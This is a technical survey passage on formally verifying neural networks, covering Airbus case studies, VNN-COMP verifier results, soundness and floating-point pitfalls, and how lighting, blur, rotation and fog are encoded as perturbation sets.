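MILP, SMT and branch and bound are complete methods for ReLU networks, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and a solver that takes a second on one image may take days on the next.

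### Airbus's stress predictor

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) describes how Airbus engineers tried a combination of these methods on a network that predicts stress in an aircraft structure. The network takes 216 loads on the aircraft and predicts 81 stresses, replacing a physical simulation that is too slow for everyday use. Faster predictions could allow maintenance to be based on each aircraft's history, whereas current programmes are often based on worst-case assumptions for the whole fleet. The network has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units. Before this study, Airbus had checked stability by sampling random inputs around a test point, which is slow and leaves many inputs untested when there are 216 values to vary.

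The property lets each load vary independently by up to 5 per cent of its value. If the original prediction for an output is above 10 in absolute value, the output may move by up to 5 per cent of that prediction. Otherwise, it may move by up to 1. The team calls this the "bow-tie" property after the shape of the permitted region, which has a knot at small stresses and wings at large ones. All 81 outputs must stay within their limits, so a single violation refutes the property for the whole data point.

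Specialists in aircraft structures provided the limits. The allowed change drops abruptly at the threshold, from 1 for a prediction of 10 to only 0.505 for a prediction of 10.1. This may partly explain why nearly all the counterexamples concerned predictions above 10.

The team took 1,000 test points that represent the operating domain and passed them through three stages:

1. An attack searched for counterexamples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that worsens the output most, while staying within the permitted inputs.
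2. CROWN tried to prove the property for the points that had survived the attack.
3. A MILP solver dealt with whatever was left, with a limit of 300 seconds per point.

For a network trained for 2 epochs (two passes through the training data), the attack refuted 442 points. CROWN proved 554 of the remaining 558, and the solver proved the last four. The whole run took 16.6 seconds on an Apple M2 Pro processor, compared with 267 seconds for the solver alone. For a network trained for 500 epochs, the attack refuted 448 points, CROWN proved 529 and the solver proved 23. Neither run left any point undecided.

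| Stages used | Time, 2-epoch network | Time, 500-epoch network |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| CROWN, then solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Attack, then solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Attack, CROWN, then solver | 16.6 s | 320 s |

Most of the time saved on the 2-epoch network came from the attack. Without it, the solver had to find 442 counterexamples itself, which was slower, and running CROWN first saved no time. CROWN mattered much more on the 500-epoch network. The 23 points it left for the solver took 307 of the 320 seconds, or about 13 seconds each.

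About 45 per cent of the points failed, and longer training made no real difference. That figure is not a defect rate, because even a perfectly accurate network can violate the bow-tie property. Suppose a stress is the difference between two loads of 100 and 80, which is 20. If the first load rises by 5 per cent and the second falls by 5 per cent, the stress becomes 29, and a network that predicted this correctly would violate the property. The verifier can't distinguish such a case from a genuine error, and Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking into looser limits.

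The networks were research prototypes, and Airbus trained later versions for stability. One approach, certified training, includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective. Ducoffe reports that when each of the five most troublesome outputs had its own network, certified training reduced the success rate of attacks on them by 5 to 10 per cent.

### How large a network can be

With 330 hidden units, the Airbus network is tiny by the standards of computer vision. VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, is the best public measure of what verifiers can do on larger networks. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each property. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

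*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 properties. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, won in 2026, as it has every year since 2021. It settled 94 per cent of the properties. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

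| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small colour images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
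| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, because their internal operations are more complicated than a ReLU. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to verify, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

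The 94 per cent also does not apply to networks in general. Benchmark proposers often choose properties near the limit of what verifiers can do and leave out the easy ones. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for the winner. The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of images that included the easy ones.

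How the developers trained a network greatly affects how easily a verifier can decide its properties. One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from six image classifiers that had certified training. In a preliminary run, α,β-CROWN tried to decide 60,000 properties of these networks, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and left 5 per cent undecided. For one widened network, it left 14 per cent undecided. Certified training also lowers accuracy. The most easily verified of the six at ε = 2/255 (two grey levels out of 255) classified 84 per cent of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66 per cent. At eight grey levels, a network of the same design classified 57 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35 per cent.

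Verification of object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them, is still at an early stage. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of one detector, a cut-down model that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million input values, roughly the size of a real camera image. Four tools refuted all six of its properties by finding a counterexample to each, which is little evidence of whether any tool could prove a property over that many inputs. Verifying the taxiway classifier is much more realistic than verifying the detector that would have to find and crop the objects for it.

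Memory is another limit. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two GPUs. Splitting both the weights and the calculations reduced peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but produced the looser bounds described above. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds identical to the last bit and saved 34 to 39 per cent of peak memory on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights, so neither technique removes the main obstacle.

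### Wrong answers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one wrong answer from eight of the 13 tools in 2026. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, a new entry, gave 955, mostly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and Vibecheck, which finished second, gave none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

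Engineers can quickly expose an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such quick check for a false proof. The developers of the verifier Marabou acknowledge a problem of this kind in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). On the vision transformers, Marabou passed the verification problem to a commercial optimiser, which could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected.

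On the same benchmark in 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be better at transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal an unsound verifier. Other benchmarks include hidden counterexamples or problems with known answers to catch such errors. The organisers also hope eventually to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

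An "unsat" result isn't always a proof, either. SobolBox, another entrant, estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer describes its "unsat" results as high-confidence but unsound. The verifier NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who cites a verified rate as safety evidence needs to say which tool and mode produced it.

### Rounding, and the network that actually runs

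A computer stores most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and rounds after nearly every operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store.

Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic can produce a false proof. This happens when the true minimum of a margin is slightly below zero but rounding pushes the calculated lower bound above zero. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented efficient ways to find such failures in two verifiers. A verifier can prevent them by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value stays between the two. PyRAT's developers say that it does this reliably on a CPU but make no such claim for GPUs, which the fastest verifiers depend on.

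Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the input limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy those limits exactly. The organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of one program. A counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof if its output misses the failure condition by 0.0001 or less.

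*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for the formula f, which uses exact real numbers, but unsound for the version that runs on the aircraft's chip, even if the verifier rounds carefully. Changing the order of additions is enough to cause a difference. In double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A GPU that adds numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in a chosen computing environment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound those networks' actual outputs. Running the verifier with more digits wouldn't have helped, because it would only have described the formula more exactly.

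They designed those networks to deceive. In an ordinary network, the difference between the formula and the deployed version is usually very small, so a proof with a large enough margin still holds after deployment. The toy network with a noise ball of 0.1 keeps a margin of at least 0.1, which errors in the seventh decimal place can't overturn. If engineers can show that no deployed score differs from the formula's by more than η, then a proof that the correct class leads by more than 2η also holds for the deployed network. Establishing η for a particular chip and its software is the hard part. It is easier for an aircraft computer that always performs the same operations in the same order than for a GPU.

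A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. ESBMC in its basic configuration settled 162, the most of any verifier that gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. The CBMC configuration that settled the most tasks, 375, gave 69 wrong answers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) studies how hard this kind of problem is in theory. If the number format has a fixed range of exponents, a moderate amount of memory is always enough to solve the problem, though the time needed may be large. It is not known whether a moderate amount of memory is also enough for floating-point arithmetic in general.

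Szász and colleagues see more promise in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every number as a whole multiple of one small unit. Its rounding error has a known limit, so a verifier can include that error in its bounds and prove a property of the network as it runs.

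## Lighting, contrast, noise and blur written as formulas

An ODD parameter such as haze or camera shake can enter a proof only if someone writes down what it does to each pixel. Let g(x, s) be a formula that takes a recorded image x and some settings s, and returns the altered image. The perturbation set is then

P(x) = {g(x, s) : every setting lies in its permitted range}.

Several common conditions have short formulas. In the table, xᵢ is the value of a recorded pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and yᵢ is its value after the change.

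| Condition | Formula | Free settings | Linear in the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | yᵢ = xᵢ + nᵢ, with nᵢ between −ε and ε | one per pixel | yes |
| Brightness | yᵢ = xᵢ + b | b | yes |
| Contrast | yᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ) | c | yes |
| Uniform haze of shade C | yᵢ = (1 − t)xᵢ + tC | t | yes |
| Blur | yᵢ = weighted average of the pixels around i | the weights, or a width σ that determines them | yes for the weights, no for σ |
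| Rotation | yᵢ = value of x at the rotated position, blended from the nearest pixels | angle θ | no |

A formula is linear in its setting if, for a fixed recorded image, each pixel value is a straight-line function of the setting. A network layer without its ReLU does the same kind of arithmetic, so any verifier can handle such a formula. The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) requires only that the perturbed images form a union of polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. Rotating an image traces a curve through the space of pixel values, which polytopes can enclose but never match exactly.

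If a condition has only a few possible settings, engineers can test them all. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) does this for a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it. The squares measure 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and so on up to the size of the image, so a picture 32 pixels wide has 31 blurred versions. Running the network on all 31 proves the property for this blur, but the blur from a real lens can vary continuously.

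### Sensor noise

Noise needs no extra formula because the noise ball is already a box, but the ODD entry still has to be converted into an epsilon. The example table for the taxiway camera allowed a noise standard deviation of up to 4 grey levels out of 255. If the noise follows a bell curve, no finite epsilon covers all of it. In an image of 1,024 pixels with independent noise, a limit of 18 grey levels either way (ε ≈ 0.07) contains the noise in every pixel about 99 per cent of the time.

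Using the same epsilon for every pixel is a simplification. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), a benchmark for software that tracks motion between video frames, includes noise whose variance grows with the signal, so bright pixels fluctuate more than dark ones. Such noise is common in low light. The property file already has separate limits for each pixel, so an engineer can set wider limits for bright pixels without complicating the file.

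The noise ball is easy to write down but hard to verify, because every pixel can vary independently. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) tests it on a toy robot car whose network finds the centre of a Lego road in a 112 by 112 pixel image. When each pixel could vary by 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, the verifier NNV could guarantee only that the predicted centre lay between columns 9 and 107. At 0.01, its bounds covered the entire image. The team saw this as a sign that the network was sensitive, but loose bounds could produce the same numbers for a stable network.

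### Brightness as one new neuron

Elboher and colleagues encode brightness by extending the network:

1. Add a layer in front of the network. Its inputs are the recorded pixels and one new neuron, b.
2. Connect each recorded pixel to its own place in the old input layer with weight 1, and connect b to every place with weight 1. The old input layer then receives xᵢ + b.
3. In the property file, fix the recorded pixels at their values and let b range from −β to β.
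4. Leave the condition on the output as it was, and run the verifier.

The recorded image appears only in the property file, so one extended network works for every image. If the engineer also lets each recorded pixel vary by ε, the same network covers noise and brightness together.

The toy network from the account of verifiers shows how much the shape of the set matters. At the data point (0.6, 0.4), a brightness shift changes the inputs to 0.6 + b and 0.4 + b. Their difference stays at 0.2, so h₁ is always 0.2, and

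m = 2·0.2 + ReLU(0.5 + 2b) − 0.4 = ReLU(0.5 + 2b).

For brightness shifts b between −0.2 and 0.2, the smallest margin is 0.1, at b = −0.2, so the property holds. A noise ball of radius 0.2 around the same point contains the input (0.4, 0.4), where h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.3 and the margin is −0.1. No change in brightness can produce this counterexample, because such a change never makes the two pixels equal.

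The verifier has to preserve this link between the pixels. Plain interval bounds compute a separate range for each pixel after the new layer, 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6. Together these ranges describe the same set as the noise ball, so the lower bound is −0.3 and the proof fails. Linear methods such as CROWN write the bounds in terms of b, so the two b terms in h₁ cancel.

### Contrast and haze

In the contrast formula, c below 1 moves every pixel towards the grey level μ, and c above 1 moves it away. The new layer's only input is c. The weight from c to pixel i is xᵢ − μ, and the constant added to each pixel's output is μ. For the toy data point and μ = 0.5, the weights are 0.1 and −0.1. For an input of (0.9, 0.3), they would be 0.4 and −0.2. Because the weights depend on the recorded image, each image needs its own network file.

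This also explains why noise is difficult to add. If the recorded pixel can vary by nᵢ, the formula becomes μ + c(xᵢ + nᵢ − μ), which contains the product c·nᵢ. Most verifiers can multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable, and Elboher and colleagues saw no immediate way round this. Adding the noise after the contrast change avoids the problem, since μ + c(xᵢ − μ) + nᵢ is linear in c and nᵢ together. This order is also more realistic for noise that arises in the sensor.

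Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, applied haze, contrast and blur to small classifiers of traffic signs and everyday objects. They formally verified only the haze and tested the other two. Their haze formula is the one in the table, and it equals the contrast formula with μ = C and c = 1 − t. Their contrast formula, before clipping to the range 0 to 1, is

yᵢ = (xᵢ − 0.5t)/(1 − t),

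which is not linear in t. However, it can be rewritten as 0.5 + c(xᵢ − 0.5) with c = 1/(1 − t), which is linear in c. As t runs from 0 to 0.5, c runs from 1 to 2, so a proof over that range of c is a proof over that range of t. A formula that looks unsuitable for a verifier may only need a different setting.

The haze results also show that robustness to noise is a poor guide to robustness in weather. For one speed-limit sign, the first of two networks failed at a noise level of 0.002 and the second at 0.006. But the first withstood more haze, lasting until t = 0.623, while the second lasted until 0.525. For another sign, both networks failed at the same noise level, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other.

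For all 30 traffic signs that Paterson and colleagues verified formally, a search by testing had already found the correct haze limit. On the second data set, the search got one limit wrong. It placed the first failure for one image at a haze level of t = 0.365, but the verifier Marabou found a failure at 0.0723. The network misclassified the image at 0.0723 and 0.15, classified it correctly at 0.18 and 0.2, and misclassified it again at 0.365. The search repeatedly halved the range of t and skipped the first interval where the network failed.

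### Airbus's taxiing classifier

Elboher and colleagues applied the noise, brightness and contrast formulas to the Airbus taxiway prototype. They cropped squares of 224 by 224 pixels, each centred on one object, from the video of the 400 flights and reduced them to 32 by 32. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3 per cent), and they used those 1,145 images as the data points.

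The team combined five noise levels, from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05, with six brightness limits, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, giving 30 combinations per image. For contrast, they fixed μ at 0.2585 and let c differ from 1 by at most γ, with nine values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9. Each Marabou query was limited to 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours), and the noise and brightness analysis of each image to 80 hours.

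The team avoided most verifier runs by reusing each proof for smaller limits and each counterexample for larger ones. On a grid with noise on one axis and brightness on the other, a staircase-shaped boundary therefore separates the proofs from the counterexamples. The algorithm starts at the highest noise and the lowest brightness. It moves to the next lower noise level after a counterexample and to the next higher brightness after a proof. For a grid with m values on each side, the number of runs is proportional to m instead of m², as long as the verifier reaches a decision each time. The team ran Marabou 13,231 times on noise and brightness and deduced the other 59 per cent of the answers. To check contrast, the team used a binary search, which needed 3,915 runs and saved 62 per cent.

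This shortcut is consistent with the haze example, in which a network failed, recovered and failed again. Those tests each used a single haze level, while each question here covers the whole range from zero change up to the limit, so a wider range always contains the narrower one.

| Perturbation | Limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 1,013 | 84 | 0 |
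| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise and brightness | 0.05 and 0.3 | 100 | 484 | 513 |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The contrast rows cover all 1,145 images, but the noise and brightness rows cover 1,097 because the analysis timed out on the other 48. The verified rate was 98 per cent for brightness shifts of up to 0.1 and 87 per cent for shifts of up to 0.5, but 21 per cent for noise of only 0.05. Noise proofs also took longer, averaging about 315 seconds at 0.05, compared with 70 to 84 seconds for brightness alone.

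Elboher and colleagues concluded that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. They found this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce some camera noise but can't control the light outdoors. Part of the result was inevitable, because a noise ball of 0.1 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1, so no network can have a higher true rate of robustness to noise than to brightness at the same limit. The study's contribution is the size of the gap, and the 829 counterexamples at a noise level of 0.1 show that the gap isn't only due to the verifier failing to finish. However, a counterexample in a noise ball is the worst arrangement of 1,024 pixel errors that the verifier could find, and random sensor noise may almost never produce it.

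The high brightness figures need a correction in the other direction. A camera can't record a value below 0 or above 1, so a real image loses detail when it gets too dark or too bright. The formula x + b has no such limits. If the average pixel is 0.26, a shift of −0.5 gives an average of −0.24, which no real image can have, and the proof doesn't cover the mostly black image that the camera would record.

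### Clipping and colour

Clipping turns out to be easy to include. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, presented Semantify-NN, a set of layers that engineers can place in front of any image network. With z = (1 + c)xᵢ + b, where c is now the change in contrast, the clipped pixel is

yᵢ = min(max(z, 0), 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

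Two ReLUs per pixel are enough to build a single layer that covers both brightness and contrast, and verifiers can already handle ReLUs. Semantify-NN also builds layers for hue, saturation and lightness from ReLUs in a similar way.

Mohapatra and colleagues compared this encoding with the simpler method of calculating the lowest and highest value of each pixel and verifying the resulting box. For lightness in a traffic-sign network, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average guaranteed range was 0.005 with the box and 0.134 with the encoding. When the verifier also split the range of lightness into smaller pieces, the guarantee grew to 0.332. A search for failures first succeeded at 0.365 on average, so little room for improvement remained. The network was the same throughout, so most of its apparent fragility in the box result came from the shape of the set being verified.

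### Blur

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. The grid of weights is called the kernel, and the operation is a convolution. For a fixed image, the result is linear in the weights. But in the usual Gaussian blur, the engineer sets a width σ, and each weight is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the neighbour. The result is not linear in σ, and no simple change of variable makes it linear, because the weights change at different rates.

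Brückner and Lomuscio, in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, avoid the problem by using kernels that are linear in the strength of the effect. They do this for camera shake, box blur and sharpening. The simplest way to build such a family is to mix the sharp image x with its fully blurred version Bx:

y = (1 − t)x + t·Bx.

For each image, Bx is a fixed picture, so t becomes one new neuron followed by a linear layer, as with contrast. By also splitting the range of t, Brückner and Lomuscio verified robustness on standard benchmarks where an earlier method had proved nothing. A drawback of mixing x with Bx is that the halfway image is a sharp picture with a blurred ghost over it, whereas a slightly out-of-focus lens gives a picture with a narrower blur and no sharp part.

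*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* presents VeriDou, a tool that lets the blur kernel vary continuously instead of following a predefined pattern. It also combines the blur with independent noise on each pixel. Earlier methods handled blur and noise separately, although a camera in poor light usually produces both.

When the manufacturer's own blur function is too complicated for a verifier, another option is to train a network to imitate it. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) did this in *veriFIRE* for an airborne infrared system from Elbit Systems that detects wildfires. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The spread depends on where in the pixel the fire lies and on a blur value that differs between sensors. The team trained a small network to compute the 25 pixel values from the fire's position,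 its intensity and the blur value. They placed this network in front of the detector and used recorded flight images as the background.

The property was that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every permitted position, blur and intensity. With up to four hours per image on a GPU, α,β-CROWN proved it for 548 of 2,011 backgrounds, refuted it for 212 and timed out on the other 1,251. The detector has only about 92,000 parameters and the property only four free settings, so the non-linear blur probably caused much of the difficulty.

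A second property of the same detector was linear in one parameter and much easier to verify. It required that the score never fall below its starting value when a fire is made up to twice as intense. Each of the 2,011 cases finished within five minutes on a single processor, giving 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples. A counterexample may be only a tiny dip in the score and does not necessarily mean that the detector missed the fire.

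The imitation network also introduces error, because it only approximates the manufacturer's function. Refaeli and colleagues checked on separate validation data that this error was below the sensor's noise floor, but they have not proved this for every setting. If they proved that no pixel of the patch is wrong by more than r, they could add a noise ball of radius r to those 25 pixels, and the result would also hold for the manufacturer's function.

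### Rotation and camera movement

To rotate an image by θ, a program finds where each new pixel was in the old picture. The pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre, comes from

(i cos θ − j sin θ, j cos θ + i sin θ).

This position usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the nearest ones. A given old pixel contributes nothing to the new one at most angles. Over a narrow range of angles, its share of the blend rises from zero to as much as 1 and falls again, and straight lines fit this spike badly.

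Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a linear verifier covers a set of images in a single pass, its proof also covers every mixture of those images. This is harmless for brightness, because a mixture of two brightness levels is another brightness level. But a mixture of two rotations of a digit overlays one on the other, and the result may look like a different digit. The verifier then can't succeed in one pass, however good the network is, and has to divide the range of angles.

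Splitting the range into smaller parts greatly extends the guarantee. For one digit classifier, a single pass guaranteed an average of 0.6 degrees. When Mohapatra and colleagues cut the range into half-degree intervals and each interval into 100 parts, the guarantee grew to 46 degrees, and the search for failures first succeeded at 51. The parts shared most of their calculations to keep the computation manageable. The team estimated that good results would need about 40,000 separate pieces without this sharing.

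The verifier must prove every piece to prove the full range, so wide ranges are harder to verify. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports an experiment with digits rotated by up to 40 degrees either way, with the range split into 200 pieces for each image. The verifier proved 82 per cent of the pieces, but the full range for only 15 per cent of the images.

Rotating a picture about its centre represents a camera that rolls around its line of sight. Other movements change the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for a camera that turns or moves in any direction. The formulas for a camera that moves assume that the scene is a flat surface, such as a runway or a road sign, with nothing in front of it. If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula is valid for any scene.

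One method first samples each pixel's value at several angles and fits straight lines just below and above the samples. The true curve may cross those lines between samples, so the method uses the pixel's maximum rate of change to calculate how far beyond them the curve could go, then moves the lines outwards by that amount. The lines are then guaranteed bounds that a verifier can use.

Durand and colleagues tried this on a network that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They could certify only 16 per cent of the test images for a camera movement of 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent for a rotation of 1 degree. An aircraft on approach routinely moves more than that. The developers had not trained the network for robustness, so a network with such training might do better.

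### Dusk, shadow and automatic exposure

The formulas for light are the easiest to verify, but they describe real light poorly. In a camera whose pixel values are proportional to the light it receives, white paint might have a value of 0.8 and the tarmac next to it 0.2. If a cloud halves the light, both values halve, to 0.4 and 0.1. A brightness shift cannot do this because it adds the same amount b to every pixel, and the paint would need b = −0.4 while the tarmac would need b = −0.1. A shift is closer to the effect of stray light in the lens.

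Multiplying every pixel by k is still linear, and equals a contrast change of c = k plus a brightness shift of b = (k − 1)μ. For the Airbus network, halving the light means c = 0.5 and b = −0.13. Both values lie inside the ranges Elboher and colleagues checked, but they checked contrast and brightness separately and left the combination for later work. Their results therefore don't cover halving the light uniformly, although their tools could probably have handled it.

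A shadow darkens only part of the picture. If the engineer draws its outline in advance, with mᵢ = 1 inside and 0 outside, the formula yᵢ = xᵢ(1 − s·mᵢ) is linear in the shadow's depth s and needs only one new neuron. The outline is difficult to handle because it moves with the sun and with whatever casts the shadow, and an edge that slides across pixels is about as non-linear as a rotation. Using a noise ball instead does not solve the problem. The ball would need a radius of 0.4 to include paint that falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and at half that radius Marabou had already found counterexamples for 1,087 of the 1,097 taxiway images. Durand and colleagues argue more generally that a large enough ball may contain the images that a change in the scene produces, but that it contains so many others that the bounds become useless.

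Automatic exposure causes a different mismatch. As dusk falls, the camera keeps its shutter open longer or amplifies the signal, so the average brightness hardly changes. A longer exposure increases motion blur, and *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* notes that noise increases substantially in low light. A proof about brightness therefore covers a change that the camera has largely removed, but not the added blur and noise. Exposure also depends on the whole scene. If another aircraft turns its landing lights towards the camera, the camera may darken the entire frame, including a person whose lighting has not changed.

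Blur formulas have a similar weakness, since they use one kernel for the whole image. *Blur2seq* (2025), a method for sharpening shaken photographs, finds that the kernels for arbitrary camera shake vary across the image. *Dynamic Gaussian Splatting from Defocused and Motion-blurred Monocular Videos* (2025) describes how blur from poor focus varies with each pixel's distance from the focal plane. A single kernel approximates blur better within a small crop around one object than over a full frame.

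Engineers can measure how well a formula fits. They could point a fixed camera at a parked aircraft, record it in different light, find the b and c that best turn one image into the other, and note the largest error r that remains in any pixel. The perturbation set would then be

yᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ) + b + nᵢ, with nᵢ between −r and r,

which is linear in all its settings. The price is the noise term. With noise of 0.05 and brightness shifts of up to 0.3, Marabou proved only 100 of the 1,097 taxiway images, compared with 1,013 for the brightness shifts alone. For a network like this one, the formula would have to match the real pixels much more closely than 0.05 before the proofs covered most of the data.

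## Fog, night and low sun built from rendered or generated images

The uniform haze formula mixes every pixel with the same grey by the same amount, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the standard physical model, which goes back to the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder, a pixel has the value

yᵢ = xᵢ·exp(−βdᵢ) + A(1 − exp(−βdᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the distance to the object in that pixel, A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. An ordinary photograph doesn't record the distances, and the formula isn't linear in β. Paterson and colleagues, who verified the uniform version, acknowledge that realistic haze requires complex models.

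Matching β to the visibility in a weather report is also difficult. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a study of driving models in synthetic fog, sets β to 0.3 for a visibility of about 500 metres and to 0.7 for about 100 metres. In the physical model, visibility is inversely proportional to β, so the second value should be five times the first. It is only about 2.3 times as large, so the visibility labels can only be rough.

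Night and low sun have no such formula. At night, headlights and street lamps brighten some parts of the image while the rest gets darker. A low sun casts shadows whose shape depends on hills and buildings that may be outside the frame. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a street sign with varying amounts of snow on it, which would be hard to describe with a simple expression.

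### Blending two pictures

One way round the missing formula is to take two pictures from exactly the same position, one in clear conditions and one in degraded conditions, and verify every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_degraded − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The blend is the clear picture at s = 0 and the degraded picture at s = 1. It is linear in s, like the mix of a sharp and a blurred picture, so s becomes one new neuron. Uniform haze is the special case in which the degraded picture is a single flat colour. No model of the optics is needed, because the degraded picture already contains their effect.

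A ReLU network is also easy to analyse along such a line. Its output is piecewise linear in s and bends only where some ReLU switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows how to find all the bends, one layer at a time. The highest and lowest outputs occur at a bend or at an end of the line, so running the network at those points gives its exact range, apart from rounding.

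However, a blend keeps distant objects more visible than real light fog would. Fog with β = 0.03 per metre preserves 74 per cent of an object's contrast at 10 metres and 5 per cent at 100 metres. The blend at s = 0.5 preserves 87 per cent at 10 metres and 52 per cent at 100, whereas real fog that preserves 87 per cent at 10 metres would preserve only 25 per cent at 100. Below full strength, a blend can't hide anything completely, because a share 1 − s of the clear picture always remains.

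The same problem affects shadows. When the sun is halfway down, a hill's shadow is shorter than at low sun, but the blend shows the full-length shadow half as dark. Engineers could reduce the error by rendering several intermediate conditions and blending only between neighbours. Each blend would still be linear in s, so verification work would grow only in proportion to the number of blends.

### Four steering networks on two simulated roads

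Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used this blend on networks that steer a car directly from camera images. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the car drove a highway loop in both directions and a 2.3-kilometre lap of an urban arterial with tighter corners. The team excluded two intersections from the lap. A conventional controller held the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph), so the networks only had to steer.

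For each road, the team trained one network on clear conditions alone and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. On the highway, the clear-trained network had 5,152 ReLUs and the mixed-trained one had 15,456. On the arterial, the counts were 50,944 and 101,888, because the networks needed a larger input image to pass the driving tests. Each network learned to imitate a larger one, which the team never tried to verify. A deeper network had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of a shallower network with the same number of neurons.

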